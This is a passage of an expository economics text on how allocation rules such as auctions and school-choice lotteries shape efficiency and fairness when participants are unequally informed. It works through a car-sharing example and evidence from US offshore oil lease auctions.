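# Allocating scarce goods among people who know different things: effects on fairness and efficiency

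## Allocation rules and the ways participants can be unequally informed

When people want more of a good than there is, some rule settles who gets it. Governments auction oil leases and radio spectrum, cities draw lots for subsidised flats, hospitals keep waiting lists for kidneys, and school districts ask families to rank schools and then match children to places. Economists call any such rule an allocation mechanism, and the people competing for the good are its participants. The mechanism determines who gets the good and what each participant pays, based on what participants report, bid or do, so changing the mechanism changes their incentives. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 Nobel memorial prize for their work on mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules to choose. Myerson's lecture, on the Nobel Prize (2018) site, describes a mechanism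 as a plan that makes a society's decisions depend on the information its members report.

Participants report whatever serves their interests, and some know more than others about the good, their rivals, or the allocation rule. How much this advantage helps them, and whether it harms anyone else, depends heavily on the rule.

### One car, two neighbours

Suppose a housing co-operative owns one car, and two residents, Ana and Ben, both want it on Saturday. The co-op could use several allocation mechanisms to decide who gets it. It could toss a coin, give the car to whoever asks first, or take a sealed bid from each resident and rent the car to the higher bidder, who pays their own bid.

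A strategy is a participant's plan for what to do given anything they might know. For example, "bid half of what the car is worth to me" is a strategy, and the $40 bid it produces when the car is worth $80 is a move. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own, given what they know.

In the sealed-bid auction, Ana and Ben each know what the car is worth to them, but know only that the other's value is equally likely to be any figure from $0 to $100. If Ben bids half his value, his bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $50, so a bid of b dollars from Ana beats his with probability b/50. If she values the car at $80, she expects to gain (80 − b) × b/50, which is largest at b = 40, half her value. The same calculation shows that bidding half is best for any other value she might have, and for Ben if Ana bids half. It is therefore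 an equilibrium for both to bid half their values, and the car then goes to whoever values it more.

### Four things one participant may know better than another

Most obviously, participants can be unequally informed about the quality of the good. When the US government auctions an offshore oil tract, a company that has already drilled an adjacent tract knows more about what lies under the seabed than rivals who have only survey data. The same problem arises with goods that people get for free. *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (2025) models a good of uncertain quality about which each participant has some private evidence. A participant whose own evidence is discouraging will accept the good only if the others' evidence is encouraging enough to outweigh it.

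Participants also know their own preferences and needs better than anyone else does. India assigns recruits in its elite civil services to "cadres", the groups of officers who serve particular states. A recruit knows which states she would rather work in, but the government learns only what its form lets her express. Bó, Caspari and Khanna (2025), in *Visibly Fair Mechanisms*, study this system, which groups the states into zones. In their simulation, merging zones so that candidates could express more comparisons raised welfare substantially on average. When only the applicants know how much they need, they may be tempted to exaggerate. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) models a planner who shares out a limited supply to one applicant after another, without charging for it. Under some conditions, the best remedy is to give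 everyone what they ask for up to a fixed limit. An applicant who wants only what she needs then has no reason to overstate it, because she gets exactly that if it is below the limit, and otherwise gets the limit even if she asks for more.

Participants can also be unequally informed about how strong the competition is. Slides from a master class at ABFER, an Asian network of finance and economics researchers, reproduce an email that a Boston parent sent to a neighbourhood parents' group in January 2005. The family liked the Philbrick school but lived outside its walking zone, and planned to rank it second. The parent wanted to know "if a lot of people are choosing Philbrick as a 1st choice", which families outside the group had to guess.

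The email also depends on knowledge of the rules, meaning how the mechanism rewards different reports. Boston at that time filled each school's places first with children who had ranked it first, so ranking a popular school second was nearly useless. The parent saw this and worried that Philbrick "might only be a good #1 selection". Economists call participants sophisticated if they work out which report will get them the best result, and sincere if they report their true preferences.

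Providers also lack some information. In *Information and fairness in resource allocation problems*, Monachou (2022) models a college that selects candidates using imperfect information, and asks whether informational differences between people can explain disparities in who is admitted. This gap is between the provider and the applicants, whereas the four above are at least partly between applicants.

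### What a good is worth, and to whom

A signal is private information relevant to a good's worth. How much one participant's signal should matter to another depends on the kind of good.

With a private value, the good's worth to a participant depends only on their own tastes or needs. Ana wants the car to visit her sister, for example, and nothing Ben knows would change what it is worth to her. With a common value, the good is worth the same to everyone, but people have different evidence about that worth, as with the oil under a tract. Values are interdependent whenever the good's worth to one participant depends partly on what others know. A pollution permit is an example because a factory can either use it or resell it at a price that depends on everyone's demand.

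*Equitable Auctions* (Finster, Loiseau and colleagues, 2024) puts private, common and mixed values on one scale. A good's worth to a bidder is (1 − c) times the bidder's own signal plus c times the average of all the signals, where c runs from 0 to 1. If two bidders have signals of 80 and 40, then at c = 0 the good has a purely private value, 80 to one and 40 to the other. At c = 1 it is worth 60 to both, and at c = ½ it is worth 70 to the first and 50 to the second.

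Whenever c is above zero, a bidder learns something about the good's worth by winning. Suppose c = 1, there are two bidders, and each signal is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. A bidder with a signal of 80 expects her rival's signal to be 50 on average, so she estimates the good's worth at 65. If she wins because her signal was higher, the rival's signal must be below 80, which makes it 40 on average and lowers her estimate to 60. This drop is called the winner's curse, and it occurs because winning suggests that others knew a reason to hold back. With nine rivals, her estimate falls from 53 to 44. A bidder who ignores the winner's curse will overpay for the things she wins.

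A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting one's true preferences is the best choice whatever others do. The co-op gets there by charging the higher bidder the *loser's* bid. Ana should then bid exactly $80. Her bid settles whether she wins but not what she pays, so a lower bid can only lose her the car at a price she would have been glad to pay, and a higher one can only win it at a price above its worth. (This relies on private values. If Ben knew something about the car's brakes, Ana would want to hear it before naming a figure.)

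### Efficient, judged when?

A rule is efficient if no other feasible rule would leave someone better off and nobody worse off. When participants have private information, whether they are better off depends on when the rule is judged. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency, which cover three stages of judgement, each with or without the requirement that participants have a reason to tell the truth. The stages are ex ante, before anyone has private information; interim, once each participant has their own; and ex post, once everything is known.

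The car example shows how the three can differ. This time nobody pays. Only Ana learns in advance whether she has to work on Saturday, and nobody knows until that morning whether it will rain. Each has a 50% chance of happening, independently of the other. The car is worth $40 to Ben in every case. To Ana it is worth $100 if she works and it rains, $60 if she works and it is dry, $30 if she is free and it rains, and $10 if she is free and it is dry. The co-op considers three rules: toss a coin; give Ana the car if it rains and Ben if it is dry; or give Ana the car if she is working and Ben if she is not. The expected gains, in dollars, are as follows.

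| Rule | Ana, knowing she works | Ana, knowing she is free | Ana, before she knows | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin toss | 40 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Weather rule | 50 | 15 | 32.50 | 20 |
| Work rule | 80 | 0 | 40 | 20 |

All three rules are Pareto efficient ex post, because whatever the weather and Ana's shifts, somebody has the car and would be worse off without it.

The coin toss is inefficient at the interim stage, because Ana prefers the weather rule whether or not she is working, and Ben does not mind. The weather rule is efficient at this stage. Under the work rule, Ana would lose her $15 if she is free, and no other change would help one of them without hurting another. But the weather rule is also inefficient ex ante, before Ana has seen her shifts, because the work rule offers her $40 rather than $32.50 and Ben loses nothing.

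The right stage depends mostly on when the co-op writes its rule. In January, the ex ante view is reasonable. On the Friday night, Ana already knows whether she is free. If she is, the ex ante view would require her to give up something real to benefit herself in a situation she knows she isn't in.

The work rule also relies on Ana's honesty. When she is free, claiming to be working gets her a car worth $20 to her on average instead of nothing, so she will always claim to be working unless the co-op can check her shifts. Among rules that use no money and leave Ana no reason to lie, none beats the weather rule, even ex ante. That is why Holmstrom and Myerson define efficiency twice at each stage, once among all rules and once among only those that leave no one a reason to lie. They also give an example of a rule that is efficient in the second sense but that the people living under it may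 unanimously reject. They call a rule durable if it can withstand such a rejection, and they prove that efficient durable rules exist.

Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, show that a rule is ex ante efficient only if a single set of weights on the participants' gains justifies its outcome in every state of the world. Ex post efficiency lets the weights change from state to state. Under the weather rule, Ana gets the car on a free, rainy Saturday, when it is worth $30 to her and $40 to Ben, which is justified only if her dollars count for at least a third more than his. Ben gets it on a dry working Saturday, when it is worth $40 to him and $60 to Ana, which is justified only if her dollars count for at most two-thirds as much as his. No fixed weights meet both conditions, so the rule is not ex ante efficient.

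Arieli and colleagues apply this to two objects and no money. When two people want the same object, a planner who wants the largest total gain does best by giving each a half chance of it and letting them bid for the other object in units of that chance. This reveals who wants the first object more, but it also involves randomising, which moves the outcome off the efficient frontier, so the participants lose some of the possible gains.

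The stage at which welfare is compared also matters in real disputes, such as the one over Boston's old school assignment rule. Troyan (2012), in *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare*, found that the interim argument for the old rule no longer holds once schools give some children priority, but that the rule still beats any strategy-proof one ex ante. Akyol, Hafalir and Miralles, in *Bayesian School Choice*, likewise found no general interim ranking between the old rule and its main strategy-proof rival. They found that the old rule did better ex ante if a pupil's values for different schools are independent.

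### Four ideas of fairness

An efficient rule can still be very unfair. Always giving Ben the car, for example, is efficient at every stage. People also mean different things by "fair", and those meanings conflict.

The simplest rule, *equal chances*, gives everyone the same probability of getting the good. *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, 2009) gives an example in which another allocation would be better for everyone. Three pupils, who all rank the schools the same way, compete for three schools with one place each. Two of them value the best school at 0.8 and the middle one at 0.2, the third values them at 0.6 and 0.4, and all three value the worst at zero. Every possible assignment is ex post efficient, since any swap hurts somebody. A lottery with equal chances is worth 1/3 to each pupil. Each would expect 0.4 if the third pupil got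 the middle school for certain and a coin toss decided which of the other two got the best school and which got the worst.

Everybody prefers the unequal chances, but assigning them requires knowing that the third pupil minds the middle school less. Nobody can learn this from the rankings, because they are identical. Under Boston's old rule, the better assignment emerged in equilibrium only because the third pupil knew what the others wanted and listed the middle school first.

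That violates *equal access*, the idea that a participant's outcome should not depend on strategic skill or on inside knowledge of the rules or the demand. Strategy-proof rules serve equal access well, so *On fairness of multi-center allocation problems* (2025) treats strategy-proofness as a fairness property. It quotes the economist Parag Pathak on how sophisticated students "lose their strategic rents" when a district changes its rule. A strategic rent is a kind of information rent, a gain a participant makes only by knowing something others do not. Strategy-proofness also brings the drop from 0.4 to 1/3, which Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues describe as the loss a district accepts in exchange for it. They cite a 1990 theorem by Lin Zhou that rules which treat participants symmetrically cannot in general be both strategy-proof and ex ante efficient.

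A strategy-proof rule removes the advantage of knowing how the rule works or how much competition there is, but not the advantage of knowing more about the quality of the goods. Even if all families rank schools truthfully, one that knows which school is about to lose its head teacher will submit a better ranking than one that doesn't.

*Surplus equity* requires that everyone who receives the good gain equally, where gain is the good's worth to them minus what they pay. *No envy* requires that nobody prefer someone else's combination of good and payment to their own. The two can conflict. Suppose two pollution permits are sold to three firms, which value a permit at $100, $80 and $50. If the seller charges both winners $50, the highest losing value, there is no envy, because the winners pay the same price and the loser would gain nothing from buying at that price. But one winner gains $50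 and the other $30. Charging the winners $60 and $40 instead gives each a gain of $40, but the firm that pays $60 would then prefer the other's price.

Finster and colleagues define surplus equity by these gaps between pairs of winners, measured after the fact. Among pricing rules that blend a single price with making each winner pay its own bid, they find that only the single price gives no envy among winners, and that it is best for surplus equity only when values are purely common. They also construct payment rules that equalise the winners' gains while still allocating the goods where they are worth most, without lowering the seller's expected revenue.

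### Envy on whose information?

When participants know different things, a no-envy requirement must specify whose information is used to judge envy. Ana may be content with her share given what she knows, but would envy someone else's if she knew what Ben knows. de Clippel (2004), in *Equity, Envy and Efficiency under Asymmetric Information*, judges each person's envy at the interim stage, using that person's own information, and shows that no envy can then conflict with efficiency.

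In his example, three people share a sum of money that will be either $1,800 or $1,200. The third person knows which. The other two each have some information, but it doesn't help them tell which, so they still consider the two sums equally likely. The second person dislikes risk (utility is the square root of money) and the other two are indifferent to it. No envy requires that the third person get at least as much as anyone else in each case, and that the other two each expect to do at least as well as the third person on average. The only way to satisfy everyone is to split the money equally every time, giving each person $600 if the sum is $1,800 and $400 if it is $1,200.

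But all three people, each judging by their own information, would prefer a deal in which the first insures the second. The second gets $498 whatever the sum, the first gets $701 if it is large or $301 if it is small, and the third gets a dollar more than before, $601 or $401. The two uninformed people then envy nobody. The third, who knows the sum, envies the first when it is large and the second when it is small. Without the informed person, the same sort of deal between the other two is both efficient and free of envy.

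De Clippel assumes that everyone will be able to verify the sum when the money changes hands, so nobody can lie about it. The conflict arises only because people know different things when they agree the terms. In a variant of the example, there is an efficient division under which all three people envy someone, whatever happens.

Fairness can also be defined without comparing participants with each other. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed one such definition, egalitarian equivalence, in 1978. It uses a reference bundle of goods, such as a pot of cash. A division is egalitarian equivalent if there is one fraction of the bundle, say 60 per cent, that would make every participant exactly as happy as their own share does. *Egalitarian Equivalence under Asymmetric Information* (de Clippel, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2012) applies this definition at the interim stage, so each participant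 makes the comparison using their own private information.

This version of fairness is compatible with efficiency more often. The two are always compatible when no participant has exclusive information, meaning that the others' pooled knowledge would reveal what any one person knows. A lie then creates a mismatch between participants' reports, which the mechanism can punish.

With exclusive information, the two can clash. Suppose two participants share some money and a quantity of a good. The uninformed one values extra units less and less. The informed one knows whether the quality is high or low and values each unit accordingly. The uninformed participant has a single expected gain, so fairness requires the informed one to get that same gain, as a fraction of the money, whether quality is high or low. If quality is high and the informed participant says it is low, she receives the low-quality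 share. Each unit in that share is worth more to her than it would be if quality were low, so she gains more by lying than by telling the truth. The only way to remove this incentive is for the low-quality share to contain only money.

So whenever quality is low, the uninformed participant must take the entire good, whether or not they want it. Suppose the two qualities are equally likely, and a unit is worth 2 to the informed participant if quality is high and 1.5 if it is low. By the paper's formula, a rule that is both fair and efficient then exists only if there is at most one unit to share. When no such rule exists, the authors pick the efficient rule under which the worst-off participant does best by this measure.

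Whoever checks an allocation may also have limited information. Bó and colleagues propose "visible fairness", which judges envy using only the coarser information in participants' forms. If recruits can rank only zones, their forms don't show envy over states within a zone, which gives the government room to pursue other aims, such as a particular distribution of recruits across states. Bó and colleagues acknowledge that asking for less information can mean giving up efficiency gains that those aims would have allowed. It seems to be up to the people who feel envy to judge whether it is still unfair when no form records it.

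### Who gains, and how much there is to gain

An information gap can change who gains from the good, reduce the total gain, or do both. The two problems need different remedies.

In the co-op's sealed-bid auction, the winner pays her own bid. The car is worth $80 to Ana, who would normally bid $40, but she accidentally sees Ben's bid without his knowing. Suppose the car is worth $30 to Ben, so he has bid $15. Ana bids $16 and wins, as she would have done anyway, so the total gain is still $80. The only effect is to move $24 from the co-op to Ana.

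Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues study school assignment under Boston's old rule, assuming that all families rank the schools alike and that schools have a strict order of priority among children. If one naive family becomes sophisticated, it does at least as well as before, and no other family does better. If it does strictly better, some other family does worse.

Sometimes unequal information lowers the total benefit and nobody gains. For example, a sound flat stands empty because an applicant turns it down after hearing one bad thing about the building, and only the outgoing tenant knows the flat is sound.

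Now suppose the car is worth $90 to Ben, so he has bid $45. He would have won without the glimpse, but Ana now bids $46 and gets the car, which is worth $10 more to him than to her. She is $34 better off and Ben is $45 worse off. The co-op takes in one dollar more, so the auction would look slightly better than usual if judged by revenue alone. If the co-op had charged the winner the loser's bid, the glimpse would have been worth nothing to Ana in either case, because she would have bid $80 whatever she saw.

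## A sealed-bid auction in which one bidder knows more

When Ana glimpsed Ben's bid, she learned something about her rival. The oil company with a well next to the tract on sale has a different advantage, because what it knows would matter to every other bidder too. Robert Wilson analysed this case in *Competitive Bidding with Asymmetric Information* (1967), in which one bidder knows exactly what the prize is worth. He found the strength of that bidder's position "rather surprising". Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber gave a general solution in *Competitive bidding and proprietary information* (1983), which economists have since tested on American offshore oil leases.

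In the model, a tract has a common value. One bidder has private evidence about it, summarized by an estimate, h, of its worth. The others have only public information, which the informed bidder also has. They know how likely each estimate is, but not which one the informed bidder holds. As in the co-op's auction, bids are sealed and the winner pays their own bid. The bidders are risk-neutral, and for now there is no minimum price. In the example below, the tract is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $10 million, and the informed bidder knows the exact figure.

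### Why the others can't stay out or bid predictably

There is no equilibrium in which the less informed bidders all stay out, even though whenever one of them wins, it has outbid someone who knows better. If they never bid, the informed bidder would offer next to nothing, say 0.01, for every tract. One of the others could then bid 0.02 and win a tract worth 0.5 on average.

Bidding a fixed amount doesn't work either. Suppose the less informed bidder always bids 0.3. The informed bidder will bid slightly more than 0.3 when the tract is worth more than that, and won't bid when it is worth less. The less informed bidder then wins only tracts worth less than 0.3. These are worth 0.15 on average, so the average loss is 0.15. Any other bid that the informed bidder can predict loses money in the same way.

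So the less informed bidders have to randomise. A bidder will only randomise between bids that earn the same on average, because otherwise she would drop the worse ones. We can therefore work out what all these bids earn from just one of them, the lowest that the strongest of the less informed bidders ever makes. An informed bidder who bids below that figure is sure to lose, so he will bid above it whenever his estimate is above it. This means the lowest bid can win only tracts worth no more than the bid itself, so it can't make a profit. It can't lose money on average either, because the bidder could choose not to bid. The less informed bidders must therefore earn exactly zero on average from every bid they use.

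That settles what the informed bidder does. He bids more when his estimate is higher. Suppose a less informed bidder happens to bid the amount that he would bid with an estimate of h. She beats him whenever his estimate is below h, so the tracts she wins are worth, on average, the average of all the estimates below h. She breaks even only if that average equals her bid. The informed bidder's rule is therefore to bid the average of all the estimates below his own, or in symbols

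b(h) = E[H | H < h],

where H stands for the estimate as the others see it, before they know what it is. In the example, the average of the numbers between 0 and h is h/2, so he bids half of what he knows the tract is worth.

He must also have no reason to bid anything else, and this depends on how the others randomise. The highest of their bids has to fall below b(h) with the same probability that the estimate falls below h. In the example, this means that their highest bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If the informed bidder bids b, he wins with probability 2b and expects to gain (h − b) × 2b, which is largest at b = h/2. (Ana faced the same calculation when she bid half her value for the car.)

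The number of less informed bidders makes no difference, as long as there is at least one. If there are ten, each bids low more often, so their highest bid has the same distribution as a single rival's would.

### Who gains from the gap

If the informed bidder knows that the tract is worth h, he wins with probability h and gains h/2 when he wins, so his expected gain is h²/2. Averaged over the tract's possible values, this is 1/6. The other bidders get nothing on average, and the seller gets the remaining 1/3.

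In this example, the informed bidder wins half the time and the others win the other half. Each side pays 1/3 on average when it wins, but the tracts the informed bidder wins are worth 2/3 on average, compared with 1/3 for those the others win. Comparing only win rates and prices would therefore miss the informed bidder's advantage.

If all the bidders were equally informed, the seller would get 1/2 on average. With no private evidence, they would all bid the average value of 1/2, and if they all knew the tract's worth, they would all bid that, which also averages 1/2. The informed bidder's 1/6 is therefore an information rent that comes entirely from the seller, which in the case of an oil lease means the public. The less informed bidders do no worse on average than they would if they knew as much as he does, because competition would then leave them with nothing as well. In this model the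 information gap only redistributes the total gain, which is 1/2 in every case because the tract always sells and is worth the same to whoever gets it.

Public information matters to the informed bidder even when it tells him nothing new. Suppose he knows that the tract is worth 0.8, and everyone learns that it is worth at least 0.5. He would have bid 0.4, but now he has to bid 0.65, the average of the numbers between 0.5 and 0.8, because the other bidders will bid more.

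The model can approximate oil companies' bids even though the companies don't choose them at random. Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, explain that each company can have slightly different evidence of its own and bid by a fixed rule based on it. The bids will then look random to anyone who can't see the evidence, and they will follow nearly the same pattern as in the model.

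### Oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico

Hendricks and Porter tested the model on offshore leases near Louisiana and Texas that the US government sold by sealed bid. Some were for "wildcat" tracts, in areas where nobody had drilled. Companies could survey these tracts only by seismic methods, so they all had similarly vague information. Others were for "drainage" tracts, next to a tract where someone had already found a deposit. The company that owned the adjacent tract, the neighbour, had drilling results, while its rivals had seismic surveys and whatever they could observe of production next door.

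The figures below cover sales from 1954 to 1969, with money in millions of 1972 dollars. A tract's value is its estimated revenue minus drilling costs, and the government's share includes royalties as well as the winning bid.

| | Wildcat | Drainage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracts sold | 1,056 | 144 |
| Tracts that produced oil or gas | 385 | 86 |
| Average number of bidders | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| Average winning bid | 2.67 | 5.76 |
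| Average value of a tract | 5.27 | 13.51 |
| Average net profit to the winner | 1.22 | 4.63 |
| Government's share of the value | 77% | 66% |

Drainage tracts were safer and worth more than twice as much, yet they attracted fewer bidders, who made nearly four times the profit. This is hard to explain if everyone was equally informed, since easy profits should have brought in more bidders. (The averages are fairly rough. The difference in profit is about twice its standard error.)

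The neighbours kept about 44 per cent of the value of the drainage tracts as profit, while the other companies made roughly nothing. As the model implies, the other companies lost money on tracts where no neighbour bid and made money on tracts where they outbid a neighbour. Hendricks and Porter (1993), in *Bidding behaviour in OCS drainage auctions*, repeated the calculation with better production data for leases sold from 1959 to 1973. Non-neighbours lost an average of $1.85 million per tract on the 12 they won without a neighbour bidding, and made an average of $1.91 million per tract on the 37 they won against one. Their overall average of $0.99 million was well within the margin of error of zero. Neighbours averaged $5.03 million on the 75 tracts they won.

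The bids are probably better evidence than the profits, because calculating profits requires guessing what price companies expected for their oil. In the model, the informed bid and the highest of the other bids follow the same distribution, but only the informed bid varies with the tract's true value. When Hendricks and Porter used only public facts about each tract, such as its size and the value of the tract next door, they narrowly failed to reject the hypothesis that the two kinds of bid followed the same equation. The equations differed once they added the tract's eventual profitability, which helped to predict the informed neighbour's bid but not the others'.

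The less informed companies, then, avoided the winner's curse. They bid on about two-thirds of the tracts, cautiously enough to break even, which is better than people usually do in laboratory auctions. But Wilson (2020), who advised the US Department of the Interior and later oil companies, recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, that the people in charge had trouble seeing what the winner's curse implied for their bids. They were often more interested in "bidding to win" than in improving their estimates.

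*Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions* (1987), by Hendricks, Porter and Bryan Boudreau, found strong support for the model with one better-informed bidder but less conclusive evidence for the model of wildcat tracts, in which all bidders have information of similar quality.

### Was there really only one informed bidder?

The informed bidder earns an information rent only if nobody else has the same information. If two bidders both know that a tract is worth 0.8, competition between them will push the price up to 0.8, and the seller will get the tract's full value. This should have been a problem for the neighbours, because 74 of the 114 drainage tracts that Hendricks and Porter studied in detail, all bordering on earlier federal leases, had more than one neighbouring company.

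The neighbours made large profits anyway, apparently because they didn't compete with each other. Fewer than a quarter of the 74 tracts drew bids from more than one neighbour. Their profits were not significantly lower on tracts with several neighbours than on tracts with one. Individual neighbours also bid less as the number of neighbours rose, whereas competing neighbours should have bid more over the range in the data. Hendricks and Porter suspect that where two neighbours did bid, one of the bids was sometimes meant only to make the sale look competitive.

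Such coordination was legal at the time. Companies that shared an oil pool often formed a joint venture to manage it, which gave them an easy way to pay a partner for staying out of the auction. The evidence for coordination is circumstantial, though, and Hendricks and Porter allow that one neighbour may instead have had much better information than the rest, who then knew little more than the other companies did. Either way, there was in effect one informed bidder, as the model requires.

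The pattern also lasted as oil prices jumped in 1973 and 1979 and more companies entered wildcat auctions. Hendricks, Porter and Spady (1989), in *Random Reservation Prices and Bidding Behavior in OCS Drainage Auctions*, extended the data to 1979 and found no similar increase in entry to drainage auctions. The average number of neighbour bids per tract hardly changed, even though the later tracts had more neighbours. If the neighbours' profits had been due to luck or a temporary shortage of bidders, higher oil prices should have attracted competition.

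The assumption that the other companies had no useful private information is less well supported. Hendricks and Porter tested it by asking whether the non-neighbours' bids helped to predict a tract's profitability after accounting for the neighbours' bids and the public facts. They accepted the assumption because their test statistic, 3.22, was below a threshold of 3.71. But 3.71 is the 5 per cent threshold for 98 and 6 degrees of freedom, and their test had 6 and 98. The correct threshold is about 2.2, so the test rejects the assumption. The effect is small, since adding the non-neighbours' bids raised the share of the variation in profits that the equation explained from 64 to 70 per cent. The other companies probably knew a little, and the model is probably a good approximation rather than exact.

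### If the tract is worth more to one bidder

The result that the gap in information only redistributes gains also depends on the tract being worth the same to everyone. It may be worth more to a company that owns the neighbouring tract. If two companies pump from the same pool, each tends to drill too much in a race to get the oil first, whereas a company that owns both tracts can avoid this waste.

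Hendricks and Porter let the tract be worth less to the other bidders by a fixed amount. Suppose this amount is 0.1 in the example. By their formula, the informed bidder then bids h/2 − 0.1, or next to nothing if this is negative, because his rivals are weaker. They stay out a third of the time but still win 40 per cent of the tracts. Each of these wins is a misallocation, because every tract is worth more to the informed bidder, and the loss averages 0.04 across all tracts, out of a possible 0.5. The redistribution also gets worse, as this small private advantage cuts the seller's revenue by a third, from 0.33 to 0.22, and raises the informed bidder's gain from 0.17 to 0.24.

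For these leases, the private element seems to have been small. If the neighbours' only advantage had been lower costs, with everyone equally informed, the other companies would have bid less, but their bids would still have followed the tracts' true worth, which they did not. Hendricks, Porter and Charles Wilson (1994), in *Auctions for Oil and Gas Leases with an Informed Bidder*, add that a private advantage would not explain why, among large bids, the neighbours' and the others' bids had almost identical distributions, unless the advantage existed only for small pools, which they find implausible.

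Hendricks, Porter and Tan, in *Bidding Rings and the Winners Curse*, also found joint bidding in the federal offshore lease sales consistent with common values. *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry* finds common values in offshore leases too, along with differences between tracts that the bidders could see and the researchers could not. Such differences complicate all of these tests for common values, because they can make bids move together for reasons unrelated to private information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), explaining the prize to Milgrom and Wilson, notes that the common-value model suits mineral rights and financial assets but that most real auctions mix common and private values.

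### Tracts that nobody gets

If the seller sets a minimum price, or reserve price, some tracts may not sell. Suppose the seller in the example refuses any bid below 0.2. The informed bidder now stays out if the tract is worth less than 0.2, bids exactly 0.2 if it is worth between 0.2 and 0.4, and bids half its worth above that. The others stay out 40 per cent of the time, because they can no longer make the bids below 0.2 that they used to make. Nobody bids 8 per cent of the time, and the tract then goes unsold.

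The loss is small, since the unsold tracts are worth only 0.1 on average. The reserve price also reduces the seller's revenue slightly, from 0.333 to 0.328, and in this example any reserve price would reduce it. Competition already forces the informed bidder to pay more than 0.2 for the good tracts, so the reserve price mostly discourages the less informed bidders from bidding.

The US government announced a low minimum price, usually $25 an acre for drainage tracts, but often rejected bids above it as too low. Between 1954 and 1979, it turned down the highest bid on 94 of 526 drainage and development tracts. (Development tracts also lay next to a discovery, but were less promising.) Hendricks, Porter and Spady looked at 89 of the rejections and found that the government had offered only 31 of those tracts again by the end of 1979, after an average wait of a year and a half. On average, the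 rejected bids were less than a sixth as large as the accepted ones, so most of these tracts were probably poor, but any oil under them went unused in the meantime.

Bidders couldn't know in advance which bids the government would reject, so they faced a reserve price that was in effect random. Hendricks, Porter and Charles Wilson give an example in which the secret reserve is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3 and the average tract is worth 6. If the informed bidder knows that the tract is worth 2, he bids 1.5, close to its full worth, because a lower bid would probably fail. A less informed rival who also bids 1.5 would win only tracts worth less than 2, and these are worth a little under 1 on average. She does better to bid more than 3 or not bid at all.

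Bids on the leases followed the same pattern. In the 295 drainage auctions from 1959 to 1979, more than 15 per cent of the neighbours' highest bids were positive but below $250,000, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the other companies' highest bids. Above $4 million, where the government almost never rejected a bid, the two groups' highest bids had about the same distribution.

The neighbours made 61 per cent of the highest bids and 79 per cent of those the government rejected. This need not mean that officials were targeting them, since they also made most of the low bids. The policy was poorly suited to recovering the information rent, because the neighbours' advantage was worth most on valuable tracts, where the government hardly ever rejected the highest bid.

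### Decisions after the sale

The basic model ends when the winner pays, but the winner of an oil lease still has to decide whether to drill, and a less informed winner may decide badly. From 1959 to 1979, non-neighbours won 29 drainage tracts that no neighbour had bid on. They drilled 24 of them and found oil or gas in 10. After drilling costs and royalties, but before subtracting their bids, they lost an average of $0.5 million per tract. That loss is within the margin of error, so it doesn't prove that the drilling was wasteful. But the neighbours had evidently thought these tracts worth less than the minimum price, and some of the wells might not have been drilled if the winners had known what the neighbours knew.

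After the auction, the government publishes the losing bids, and the winner can learn from them. *Information Design in Common Value Auction With Moral Hazard* (2026) reports that winners of offshore leases explored more often when the losing bids were higher, which suggests that they used their rivals' bids to judge the tract. This learning could also help the seller. *Optimal Selling Strategies for Oil and Gas Leases with an Informed Buyer* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 1993) shows that a less informed company will bid more if it expects to find out after the sale whether the tract is worth drilling, because it can then avoid paying for a useless well. The informed company has to bid more in response.

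### Shutting the neighbour out

Hendricks, Porter and Tan also asked how the government could get the whole value of a drainage tract. In theory, it should refuse to sell to the neighbour. In the example, the remaining bidders would all know equally little and would bid 0.5 each, so the seller would recover the full 1/2. (If drilling is expensive, the government would also have to give the neighbour a small share of the returns in exchange for honest advice on whether to drill.)

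They doubt that this would work, because the neighbour could get another company to bid on its behalf and settle up later through their shared production, and the government would be unlikely to detect it. The damage would depend on the selling method. Suppose the government posts a price of 0.5 and draws lots among the companies that apply. The neighbour can send nine front companies when the tract is worth more than 0.5 and none otherwise. A single genuine applicant then has a one in ten chance of getting a good tract but is certain to get a bad one, so applying loses it about 0.11 on average. Once the genuine applicants have given up, the neighbour buys only the good tracts and the seller gets 0.25 on average, less than the 1/3 from the ordinary sealed-bid auction. Front companies would not help the neighbour in the sealed-bid auction, because only the highest bid counts.

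Another weakness of the posted price is that the government has to know what the average tract is worth to set it. Wilson warned, from his experience of designing real auctions, that a design has to cope with variations and can't depend on the common knowledge that theorists assume when they first explore a problem. The sealed-bid auction does well by this standard because the seller doesn't need to know anything about the tract. The bidders still need a fair idea of what their rivals know, though.

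How unfair the neighbours' profits were depends partly on how they got their information. They had bought the adjacent tracts in earlier auctions and paid for the wells, and at least some must have realised that a discovery would give them an advantage in the next sale. Hendricks, Porter and Tan think this probably raised bids on wildcat tracts. They estimate that the government recovered essentially the whole value of the wildcat tracts it sold from 1954 to 1973, while companies kept about 30 per cent of the value of the drainage and development tracts. If companies bid more for wildcat tracts because they expected this advantage, the government had already collected part of that 30 per cent, and the difference between the two kinds of sale was smaller than it looks.

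## How the payment rule changes the value of an information advantage

An oil company that knows more about a tract than its rivals earns an information rent when the winner pays its own bid. Under a different payment rule, the same information could earn it far more, or nothing at all. The best-known alternative is the second-price auction, the strategy-proof rule from the co-op example, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. But Milgrom and Weber (1982) point out in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* that the argument for bidding the good's worth requires each bidder to know that worth, and someone bidding for an unknown amount of oil doesn't.

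### Why almost any bid will do

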